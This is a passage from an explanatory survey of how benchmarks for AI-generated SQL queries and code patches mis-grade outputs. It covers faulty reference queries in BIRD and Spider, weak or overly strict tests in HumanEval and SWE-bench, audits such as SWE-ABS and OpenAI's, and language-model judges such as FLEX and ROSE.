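The exact ranks are much less certain. GSR fell nine places to 13th with full corrections, but rose to third when only the references were corrected. Ten of the 16 systems originally scored between 56% and 62%, so a few questions can move a system several places. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±9 points. With only 16 systems, the observed correlation is 0.32, but the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7. It seems safe to conclude that faulty references distort BIRD's ranking, but the corrected sample is too small to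 establish the true order.

### SQLDriller: answering the question on a tiny database

Yang and colleagues built SQLDriller, a tool that automatically looks for faulty reference queries. Comparing a question directly with a query is difficult because a question has no formal meaning that a program can check. But if a database has only a few rows, a language model can read them and work out the answer without writing SQL. SQLDriller compares this answer with the reference query's result.

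One Spider question asks for the name of each aircraft and how many flights it has completed. The reference joins the aircraft to their flights with an inner join and counts the rows for each aircraft. SQLDriller checks it in three steps:

1. A model writes ten candidate queries for the question, with instructions to make them as different as possible. One of them might use a left join, which keeps aircraft that have no flights.
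2. An equivalence checker compares the candidates with the reference. If two queries aren't equivalent, it tries to find a counterexample database, using VeriEQL with up to ten rows per table and then test suites if necessary. Here it could produce two aircraft, Boeing and Airbus, and a single flight by Airbus.
3. GPT-4 reads the question and these rows and answers that Boeing has 0 flights and Airbus has 1. The left join returns the same result, but the reference leaves out Boeing.

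SQLDriller gives each query a point for every counterexample database on which the query's result matches the model's answer. If a candidate scores higher than the reference, SQLDriller proposes it as a replacement.

The rows have to look realistic. In one test, the checker generated a dog aged 2,147,483,648, and the model treated the value as an error and left it out of the average age. SQLDriller therefore limits numbers to plausible ranges and uses ordinary names. The tables also have to be small. On a benchmark of business databases, GPT-4 answered correctly 42.1% of the time with at most five rows per table and 17.5% of the time with 100.

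Yang and colleagues tested SQLDriller on 500 training questions from each benchmark, which they had also reviewed by hand:

| | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty references found by hand | 183 | 272 |
| Of these, flagged by SQLDriller | 149 (81%) | 207 (76%) |
| Of these, repaired correctly | 110 (60%) | 142 (52%) |
| Correct references flagged by mistake | 35 of 317 (11%) | 28 of 228 (12%) |

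In most of the misses, none of the counterexamples exposed the fault, often because the model hadn't written a correct candidate. The mistaken flags all occurred because the model answered the question wrongly. SQLDriller is accurate enough to help a human reviewer, but not to correct a benchmark on its own.

### Why the two audits moved scores in opposite directions

Four senior students then spent about 80 hours per benchmark reviewing the evaluation questions using SQLDriller's proposals. They found faulty references for 768 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set (50.1%) and 810 of Spider's 2,147 test questions (37.7%). These rates are similar to Jin and colleagues', but all six systems that Yang and colleagues regraded lost points, from 5.6 to 8.2 on BIRD and from 18.5 to 23.9 on Spider.

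The choice of systems is probably part of the explanation. All six had learned from the benchmarks' own training questions, through fine-tuning or worked examples, so they often repeated the annotators' mistakes. For RESDSQL, which lost the most, the inner join alone caused 103 wrong verdicts under the original references. CodeS models, also fine-tuned on these questions, lost points in both studies when the auditors fully corrected the benchmark. In the formula, s was larger than r for these systems and smaller than r for most systems in Jin and colleagues' study.

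Yang and colleagues also adopted strict conventions. A question about "the names of the teachers and how many courses" they teach must return teachers with no courses, and a question about the city with the most competitions must return every city that ties for first place. Many users would accept an answer that leaves out teachers with no courses. Yang and colleagues corrected reference queries that broke these conventions, and called only 33 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions ambiguous (about 2%). In their own audit, Jin and colleagues called 78 of 498 questions ambiguous (16%). If both kinds of answer are acceptable, part of the drop on Spider comes from marking reasonable queries wrong.

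### Accepting several references

When a question has several reasonable readings, a benchmark can store a reference query for each and accept any answer whose result matches at least one of them. In July 2023, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (BIRD) adopted this idea for ties, announcing that queries with and without the tied rows were both valid.

Using several reference queries per question also reduces the damage from an annotator's mistake, since a correct answer still passes if one of the other references is correct. But each additional reference adds a result that a wrong query could match, and a faulty reference still lets through any query with the same fault. Annotators must also think of the alternatives in advance.

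Yang and colleagues accepted both the original and the corrected query for questions they considered ambiguous. Scores rose by less than 0.5 points on Spider and 0.9 on BIRD. The effect was small because they rarely labeled questions ambiguous. It could be much larger under Jin and colleagues' broader definition of ambiguity.

Jin and colleagues instead rewrote ambiguous questions so that only one answer was right. Their version of the Grand Prix question asks for the driver's ID and specifies all years of the race. This makes grading simpler, but real users rarely write such precise questions. Accepting several reference queries keeps the original wording but cannot show whether a model chose the reading the user intended. If the shop's manager asks for sales and means net sales, a query for gross sales may pass and still mislead the manager. The model could avoid this only by asking what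 the manager meant, which some later benchmarks test.

### Corrections by the maintainers

BIRD's maintainers have corrected the benchmark several times. In September 2023 they released a cleaner development set, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. They published Mini-Dev in June 2024 as a set of "high-quality examples", and Arcwise's experts later found faults in about a third of it.

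The largest revision came on 6 November 2025. BIRD (2025) announced that five PhD researchers, supported by engineers and master's students, had reviewed the entire development set and corrected questions, hints and queries. Arcwise and other users had reported problems. The maintainers argued that some ambiguity is inherent in natural language, and said they would add a setting in which models can ask for clarification. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 16 models on the revised set, at 68.97%.

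The announcement includes an example that still seems ambiguous. The question asks whether the school with the highest free meal rate in Alameda County is a charter school, which grades it serves, what its SAT performance level is, and how far its rate deviates from the county average. The reference query returns ten columns, including the number of free meals and the total enrolment. A query that returned only the four requested facts would fail BIRD's official test.

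BIRD's official collection now contains the revised development set, Mini-Dev and a filtered training set of about 6,600 questions. *BIRD Obfuscation* (2026), a dataset derived from BIRD, removed 2,739 of its initial 10,164 questions after comparing them with the revised development set and the filtered training set, which gives some idea of how much BIRD's maintainers changed.

Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the reference queries, while Arcwise-Plat also corrects the questions and hints. In ReViSQL, a 2026 project summarised by the website OpenTrain, SQL experts checked about 2,500 BIRD training questions. They corrected faults in 61.1% of the questions in one subset, and training on the corrected data raised accuracy by 8.2% to 13.9%. According to OpenTrain, a later ReViSQL model scored 92.96% on Arcwise-Plat, and the project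 calls this human-level accuracy. The human score is also 92.96%, but it comes from BIRD's original questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Spider 2.0 also changed in July 2025, when its maintainers rewrote 71 of the 121 questions that have public references. Jin and colleagues' extended paper reports that the rewrite reduced the share of faulty questions only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new faults in six questions. One revised question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist fatalities but defines it as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100%. The maintainers updated the reference queries on 29 October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had finished their audit. The 62.8% figure therefore describes an older version of Spider 2.0-Snow, just as the 52.8% figure describes the first version of Mini-Dev.

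Researchers can now use cleaner questions for development, but they need to say which version they used, since scores on different versions aren't comparable. BIRD's official ranking also includes scores on a test set that its maintainers keep secret so that models can't train on it. Outside auditors therefore can't check the reference queries behind those scores, including the 81.67% quoted earlier.

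## Unit tests for generated programs and patches

Text-to-SQL benchmarks can compare results because a query always returns a table. A general program may sort a list, change a file or fix a bug in someone else's code, so most benchmarks for such programs use unit tests instead. A unit test runs the code on one chosen input and checks the outcome. Suppose the shop's developer asks a model for a Python function that adds up the completed orders in a region, and the model forgets the status, as in query A:

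```
def revenue(orders, region):
    return sum(o["amount"] for o in orders if o["region"] == region)

assert revenue(four_orders, "North") == 350   # passes
assert revenue(five_orders, "North") == 350   # fails, because the function returns 410
```

A benchmark with only the first test accepts this function. Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is correct, just as agreement on a few databases doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent. Tests can also be too strict. If a test calls `region_revenue`, a name the developer never mentioned, a correct function with a different name fails.

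### Scores over several attempts

A model usually writes a different program each time it attempts a task. Benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs per task gives a noisy estimate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI instead generated a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated

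pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 0.92. Putting the pass rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.83, and this shortcut is too low on average.

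Pass@1 is the relevant figure for silent errors because most users take the first program they get. Using a higher k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 232 problems from China's national programming olympiad and the ICPC, a contest for university teams. OpenAI's o4-mini, writing in C++, had a pass@1 of 46.1% and a pass@8 of 61.2%, but a user without the contest's tests would have no way to benefit from the extra 15 points.

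### EvalPlus and HumanEval

Chen and colleagues' paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. Each task consists of a function's name, its parameters and a short description, and there are 9.6 tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) how easily wrong programs pass these tests. One task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorts the elements correctly but then converts them to a set and back to a list. Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set, though small integers often come out in ascending order. They do for HumanEval's inputs, so the program passes, but given two copies of [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

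Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to generate more inputs automatically:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing inputs, then writes about 30 new ones that are meant to be difficult.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs according to their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, repeats or removes part of a string, and inserts, replaces or removes items in a list. This produces about 1,000 more inputs per task.
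3. The program discards invalid inputs. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions, such as n > 0.
4. EvalPlus runs the generated program and the reference solution on every input, and rejects the program if any output differs.

The average number of tests per task rose to 764.1. GPT-4's score on a single attempt fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now scored above it.

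As with SQL, some reference solutions were wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's, or 11%, and rewrote them. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because a pair of brackets was missing. None of the original tests had revealed this error.

Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a small number of extra tests:

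| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4 |
| Plus tests that run every branch of the reference code | 11.3 | 86.0 |
| Plus tests that detect small artificial changes to the reference | 11.4 | 82.9 |
| Plus tests that reject other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0 |
| All generated tests | 764.1 | 76.2 |

Four well-chosen tests per task lowered GPT-4's score almost as much as 750 automatically generated ones. The best way to choose them was to use mistakes that other models had actually made.

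### Measuring tests by the wrong programs they reject

A collection of wrong programs can also serve to grade the tests themselves. The obvious measure is the share of wrong programs that a set of tests rejects, but common mistakes dominate it. In this small example, a cross marks a failed test:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | ✗ | | ✗ | |
| Program 2 | | ✗ | ✗ | |
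| Program 3 | | ✗ | ✗ | |
| Program 4 | | | | ✗ |

On its own, test 2 rejects two of the four programs. But programs 2 and 3 fail the same tests, so test 2 detects only one of three patterns of failure. If a thousand more contestants had made program 2's mistake, test 2 would reject almost all the programs but still detect only that one pattern.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, correct for this by treating the table as a matrix of ones and zeros. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 3 here. For each problem, they keep a number of programs equal to the rank, choosing ones whose failed tests overlap as little as possible. The rank also limits how many tests a problem needs. Column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, so any of these programs that fails test 3 also fails test 1 or test 2. Tests 1, 2 and 4 are therefore enough to tell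 all the patterns apart.

TC-Bench is a benchmark of 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, built from about 2.2 million contest submissions. Thirteen language models wrote tests for these problems using five methods. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, rejected 63% of the wrong programs. On a sample of 100 problems, another method rejected nearly 100% of all the wrong programs that contestants submitted, but only a little over 50% of those in TC-Bench.

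Luo and colleagues removed every program that failed more than 80% of the official tests, so the 63% covers only the harder cases. Newer models also probably write better tests. For both reasons, the 63% doesn't mean that 37% of wrong programs would pass in practice. But the gap between 100% and 50% is a good reason to distrust any test generator evaluated only on an unfiltered set of wrong programs.

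In OJBench, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that every model they examined, including the strongest of early 2025, scored lower as they added tests. An extra test can never raise a score, because a program must pass all of them, but the decline shows that the models' programs contained mistakes that a few tests would have missed. OJBench therefore uses all of the contest organisers' tests, an average of 31.8 per problem. Organisers have a strong incentive to write thorough tests, because they judge contestants' programs by these tests alone.

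### Where SWE-bench gets its tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can resolve real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers resolved each issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that usually comes with new or modified tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark uses the code from before the change, the text of the issue, the developers' patch and two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and detect damage to existing features. The model is given only the old code and the issue. A plausible patch passes all the tests, whether or not it is correct.

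SWE-bench judges generated patches with tests that developers wrote to check their own changes. Those developers knew how they had solved the problem, and other developers could read the code before accepting it. The developers who wrote the tests had no reason to anticipate every wrong solution that somebody else might submit, or to avoid relying on names and details of their own solution. SWE-bench can therefore accept wrong patches and reject correct ones.

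*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the studies below use this set.

### Comparing plausible patches with the developers' own

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Running all of the project's test files exposed errors in 7.8% of the patches and lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and an existing function could no longer decode it. The test for that function was in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run for this task.

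PatchDiff looks for differences in behaviour between a plausible patch and the developers' patch. It traces which functions call the changed code and uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the plausible patches.

A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which incorrectly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really are imaginary.

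For the other 51 patches, they couldn't tell, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in dispute. One issue, for example, is a request for a way to save a figure to a file without a crash. The developers' patch keeps the figure's drawing canvas available after the figure is reloaded and the agent's patch doesn't, but the issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of plausible patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. The 11% estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%. Better tests can't narrow this range much, because someone first has to decide what the issue requires.

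Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests in *UTBoost* and reviewed by hand any case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. To resolve one issue in the plotting library seaborn, for example, a patch must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. UTBoost added a test with missing values only in x, and one agent's patch stopped with an error because the two lists no longer had the same length.

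On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches across 26 tasks. Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench's own script parsed the test logs incorrectly. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the script could record a comment as the test's name and lose the real result. Correcting the script exposed 79 wrong patches.

### SWE-ABS, step by step

In 2026 the same first author and another team published a more aggressive method. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, use GPT-5 to look for wrong patches that would pass the current tests, then write tests to stop them. The process has two stages. The first makes sure that tests run all the code the fix affects:

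1. **First tests.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' patch and their tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases.
2. **Loosening.** GPT-5 revises tests that depend on details of the developers' patch. One test demanded the exact wording of an error message. The revised version checks only that the message mentions the expected and actual columns.
3. **Slicing.** A program starts from the lines that the developers changed. It follows the variables forward to the lines that use them and backward to the lines that set them, staying within the same function or class. The result is a list of lines that the fix could affect.
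4. **Coverage.** A tool records which of these lines the tests run. GPT-5 then writes tests for the lines they miss.

A test can run a faulty line without noticing the fault, so the second stage deliberately creates faults:

5. **Plausible wrong patches.** GPT-5 alters the developers' patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. These mutants play the part of the neighbour queries in Zhong and colleagues' method. In one task, a file reader should treat "NO" as a missing value in any mixture of capitals and small letters. A mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No".
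6. **Filtering.** Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the developers' patch. On a sample of 100 mutants, the votes on behaviour matched human labels 98% of the time.
7. **New tests.** For each wrong mutant that still passes, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the developers' patch passes. If a mutant is equivalent to the developers' patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

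The main example in the SWE-ABS paper is a Django issue about passing the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the developers' patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string. Twenty-five agent-written patches leave out the conversion and pass. SWE-ABS adds a test with a number as the password, and all 25 fail.

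This difference is real but fairly mild, because a numeric password would make Python stop with an error message that the user would notice. It is also debatable whether a request to reorganise the code includes support for numeric passwords. A Django issue about permissions is a clearer example of a silent error. A button in the administration pages should appear for anyone who has permission to add records. One agent's patch also requires permission to change them, so the button silently disappears for some users who should have it.

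Yu, Cao and colleagues took the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and retested the 11,041 patches that had passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved from second to first, with 65.4%. The table compares the effect of different sets of tests on the same patches:

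| Added tests | Tasks with at least one rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, first tests only | 190 | | 10.3 points |
| SWE-ABS, with slicing and coverage | 198 | | 11.3 points |
| SWE-ABS, with mutants | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |

GPT-5's first tests account for most of the effect. Slicing and coverage add one point, and the mutants add about three. UTBoost's smaller effect may therefore come as much from its older model as from its simpler method.

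### How often the added tests reject correct patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues read the added tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks (10.6%), they found tests that enforce a detail of the developers' patch. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain values. The developers fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters. A new test rejects any longer output, although the issue doesn't mention a limit.

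The paper reports a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests rejected. The researchers corrected the faulty tests they had found before calculating the headline figure of 19.78%, so it doesn't include those mistakes.

Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total, and the average fall in score to 11.2 points. So about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after correction. Some of their tests may still be too strict.

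The researchers also studied 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This supports the view that most rejections are deserved. But they sorted the patches by type of error and did not separately judge whether each one was acceptable. A review by people who had never seen the developers' patch would give a better estimate of how many rejections are deserved.

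### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's audits found the opposite problem more often. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% |
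| Tests check features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers happened to create, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. Another task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

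A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the developers' patch in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter from the release notes of a later Django version, and the hidden tests required that parameter. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages.

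OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Low-coverage tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

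### Why the estimates differ

SWE-ABS suggests that the tests are far too weak, while OpenAI found mainly tests that are too strict. Both can be right because they looked at different outputs. SWE-ABS retests only patches that have already passed, so it can find patches that the original tests wrongly accepted but not ones they wrongly rejected. OpenAI's first audit selected tasks that a strong model often failed. This favored tasks with overly strict tests, which cause such failures, over tasks with weak tests, which are easier to pass.

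For the same reason, the 59.4% does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. It refers to 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The figures for SWE-Bench Pro are harder to reconcile. SWE-ABS found at least one wrongly accepted patch, by its own standard, in 97 of 150 sampled tasks (64.7%), compared with OpenAI's 4.1% or 9.4%. Several differences contribute:

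- SWE-ABS sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed. OpenAI's reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. If every model passes a task with an incomplete fix, there are no failures to examine.
- SWE-ABS counts a task if a single patch from any of 13 agents fails a single new test. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests left out so much of the requested feature that the task was broken.
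- OpenAI's percentages cover tasks where low coverage was the most common label. A task with both weak and overly strict tests may appear only under strict tests.
- SWE-ABS takes the developers' patch as the standard of correct behaviour. Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide whether most of the differences they examined were errors, but a test written to match the developers' patch would reject many of those patches.

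The last point makes SWE-ABS's 19.78% look somewhat high as an estimate of wrong patches. PatchDiff's 11% looks low because it counts every undecided patch as acceptable. The two studies also tested different agents. Probably at least a tenth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are wrong, and a fifth is plausible.

The former top agent's true success rate is also not 62.2%, because SWE-ABS removed passes it classified as undeserved but didn't restore patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected. The agent failed 106 of the 500 tasks on the original benchmark, and OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests caused some of those failures. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which is hard to reconcile with either audit or with SWE-ABS.

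### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Some evaluations now ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge a change into its main code. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already warned that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents perform in practice, citing problems such as formatting and general code quality, which tests rarely check.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's test results with maintainers' judgments. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated changes. Because maintainers might reject even a change that the project once accepted, METR adjusted the results using human-written patches as a baseline. It still found that maintainers would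 not merge about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. According to a summary on daily.dev, the average difference between the benchmark's scores and the maintainers' merge rates was 24 percentage points.

Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they failed to do what the issue asked or broke other code, and others because the code quality was poor. Poorly written code may still work, so the half that maintainers rejected is an upper limit on the share of wrong patches, and probably well above the true share. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer could revise a change after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may do better.

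## Language models as judges of correctness

A maintainer can spot a wrong change that passes every test, but hiring experts to read thousands of outputs is too expensive for most benchmarks. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge instead. In benchmarks for database queries, the judge usually sees the reference query and decides whether the generated query is an acceptable alternative. In live use there is no reference query, so the judge has only the question, the schema, the generated query and sometimes some data.

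### Judging with a reference query

*LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023) introduced two prompts that later studies have reused. In Miniature & Mull, the model has to imagine a small database, work out what both queries return on it, and then change the data in search of a counterexample. For query A, adding a cancelled order in the North would produce one. In Explain & Compare, the model has to explain both queries and decide whether their logic differs significantly, which lets small differences pass. Neither prompt includes the user's question, so a faulty reference leads to wrong verdicts, just as it does with execution accuracy.

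Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, gave the judge more information: the question, any hint, the schema and both queries. FLEX first runs the two queries on the benchmark's database and then chooses one of two checklists:

| | If the results match | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find wrong queries that match by coincidence | Find correct queries that execution accuracy rejects |
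| Checklist | Tables and columns, filters, missing values, ties and repeated rows, needless clauses that change the result | Harmless differences in columns or number formats, other valid readings of the question, a faulty reference |
| Does the judge see the results? | No | Yes |

Kim and colleagues tested FLEX on 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD. Half of the queries returned the same result as the reference query. Three SQL experts found that 21 of these 100 matching queries were wrong and 17 of the other 100 were right, so execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 81% of the queries. GPT-4o with FLEX's prompts agreed with them on 93.5%, making 12 mistakes on the matching queries and one on the others.

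Two graders can also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. For execution accuracy c is 0.5 here, so κ is (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.62. FLEX reached 0.87, while LLM-SQL-Solver's method, also with GPT-4o, reached only 0.52.

Kim and colleagues hide the two queries' results from the judge, GPT-4o, when they match, because showing them makes it too likely to accept a wrong query. When Kim and colleagues always showed the results, the judge was right about 82 of the matching queries instead of 88. Removing the reference query had a much larger effect, lowering κ to 0.29, while removing the user's question lowered it only to 0.80. GPT-4o seems to have worked mainly by comparing the two queries.

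Kim and colleagues then regraded 50 published systems. Scores rose by an average of 2.6 points on both Spider and BIRD. Systems moved an average of 1.7 places in the Spider ranking and at most eight, and an average of 2.2 places in the BIRD ranking and at most five. SuperSQL rose from third to first on BIRD as its score went from 57.4% to 64.1%. Fine-tuned systems, which already write like the annotators, gained little. Scores fell on BIRD's hardest questions because execution accuracy had wrongly accepted more queries than it had wrongly rejected.

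FLEX did much worse in a later test. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, collected 585 generated queries for Spider and BIRD on which two experts agreed. Their own method, ROSE, uses two judges. If the results differ, a "Prover" decides without the reference whether the query answers the question. A "Refuter" then compares any query the Prover accepts with the reference and can overturn the decision. If the results match, only the Refuter checks the query. The published rates imply these counts, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge:

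| Method | Correct queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 255 | 3 | 0.26 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 339 | 0 | 0.12 |
| FLEX | 119 | 4 | 0.57 |
| ROSE without the Refuter | 26 | 59 | 0.61 |
| ROSE | 39 | 9 | 0.80 |

Execution accuracy accepted only three wrong queries in Pei and colleagues' set, compared with 21 in Kim and colleagues' smaller one. Pei and colleagues' test therefore shows how well a judge recognizes correct queries that execution accuracy rejects, but it contains almost no errors like query A's. FLEX's κ also depended on the model used as the judge, falling to 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with DeepSeek-R1. An agreement figure for a prompt applies only to the model and queries used to measure it.

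### Queries that contain AI operators

Judges are especially useful when two correct queries can return different results. Some databases let a query call a language model on each row, for instance to classify whether a film review is positive. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference query finds 9 positive reviews, while a generated query with a slightly different prompt finds those 9 and 2 more. Both results are reasonable, but the generated query is marked wrong under execution accuracy.

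Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues checked generated queries by hand and graded them with several methods, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Their percentages imply 36 queries for Google's BigQuery (25 correct) and 15 for ThalamusDB, an academic system (12 correct). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct queries a method accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong queries it rejects.

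| Method | BigQuery: TPR | BigQuery: TNR | ThalamusDB: TPR | ThalamusDB: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 36% | 91% | 25% | 33% |
| Miniature & Mull | 68% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Miniature & Mull, with results | 56% | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Explain & Compare | 76% | 91% | 92% | 67% |
| Explain & Compare, with results | 84% | 82% | 92% | 67% |
| Split queries | 100% | 91% | 92% | 100% |

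One wrong query left out a necessary `DISTINCT`. Execution accuracy accepted it because the database happened to contain no duplicates. Miniature & Mull caught the mistake because the model made up an example database with duplicates. Another query used `UNION DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, where the task needed `UNION ALL`. Explain & Compare accepted it when given the two identical results. On BigQuery, however, the results helped Explain & Compare accept two more correct queries.

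The method in the last row separates each query into its ordinary SQL and its requests to the language model. It runs the parts as well as the whole, and the judge scores each part. This seems like a sensible way to keep a harmless difference in wording from hiding a real error in the SQL. But the ranking of the judges is uncertain, because a single query changes the TPR on BigQuery by 4 points and ThalamusDB had only three wrong queries. The evidence against execution accuracy is much stronger, since it rejected 25 of the 37 correct queries.

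### Judging without a reference query

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested judges that work without a reference. The simplest is a direct critique, in which a model is given the question, schema and query and answers "correct" or "incorrect". They compared it with two methods of their own.

In **round-trip critique**, a model that sees only the query and the schema writes the question that the query would answer. A separate model call then rates how closely this question matches the user's on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method rejects queries that score below 4.

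**Synthetic execution consistency** works like a unit test. A model reads the question and the schema, invents a plausible answer, and writes small tables for which that answer is right. In another version, it writes the tables first, then works out the answer. The database engine runs the generated query on these tables, and the method rejects the query if the result differs from the expected answer.

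Query A, which leaves out the status filter, could go through the two methods like this:

| | Round-trip critique | Synthetic execution consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | "What is the total amount of all orders in the North?" | Expected answer 300, with the orders (1, North, completed, 200), (2, North, completed, 100) and (3, North, cancelled, 50) |
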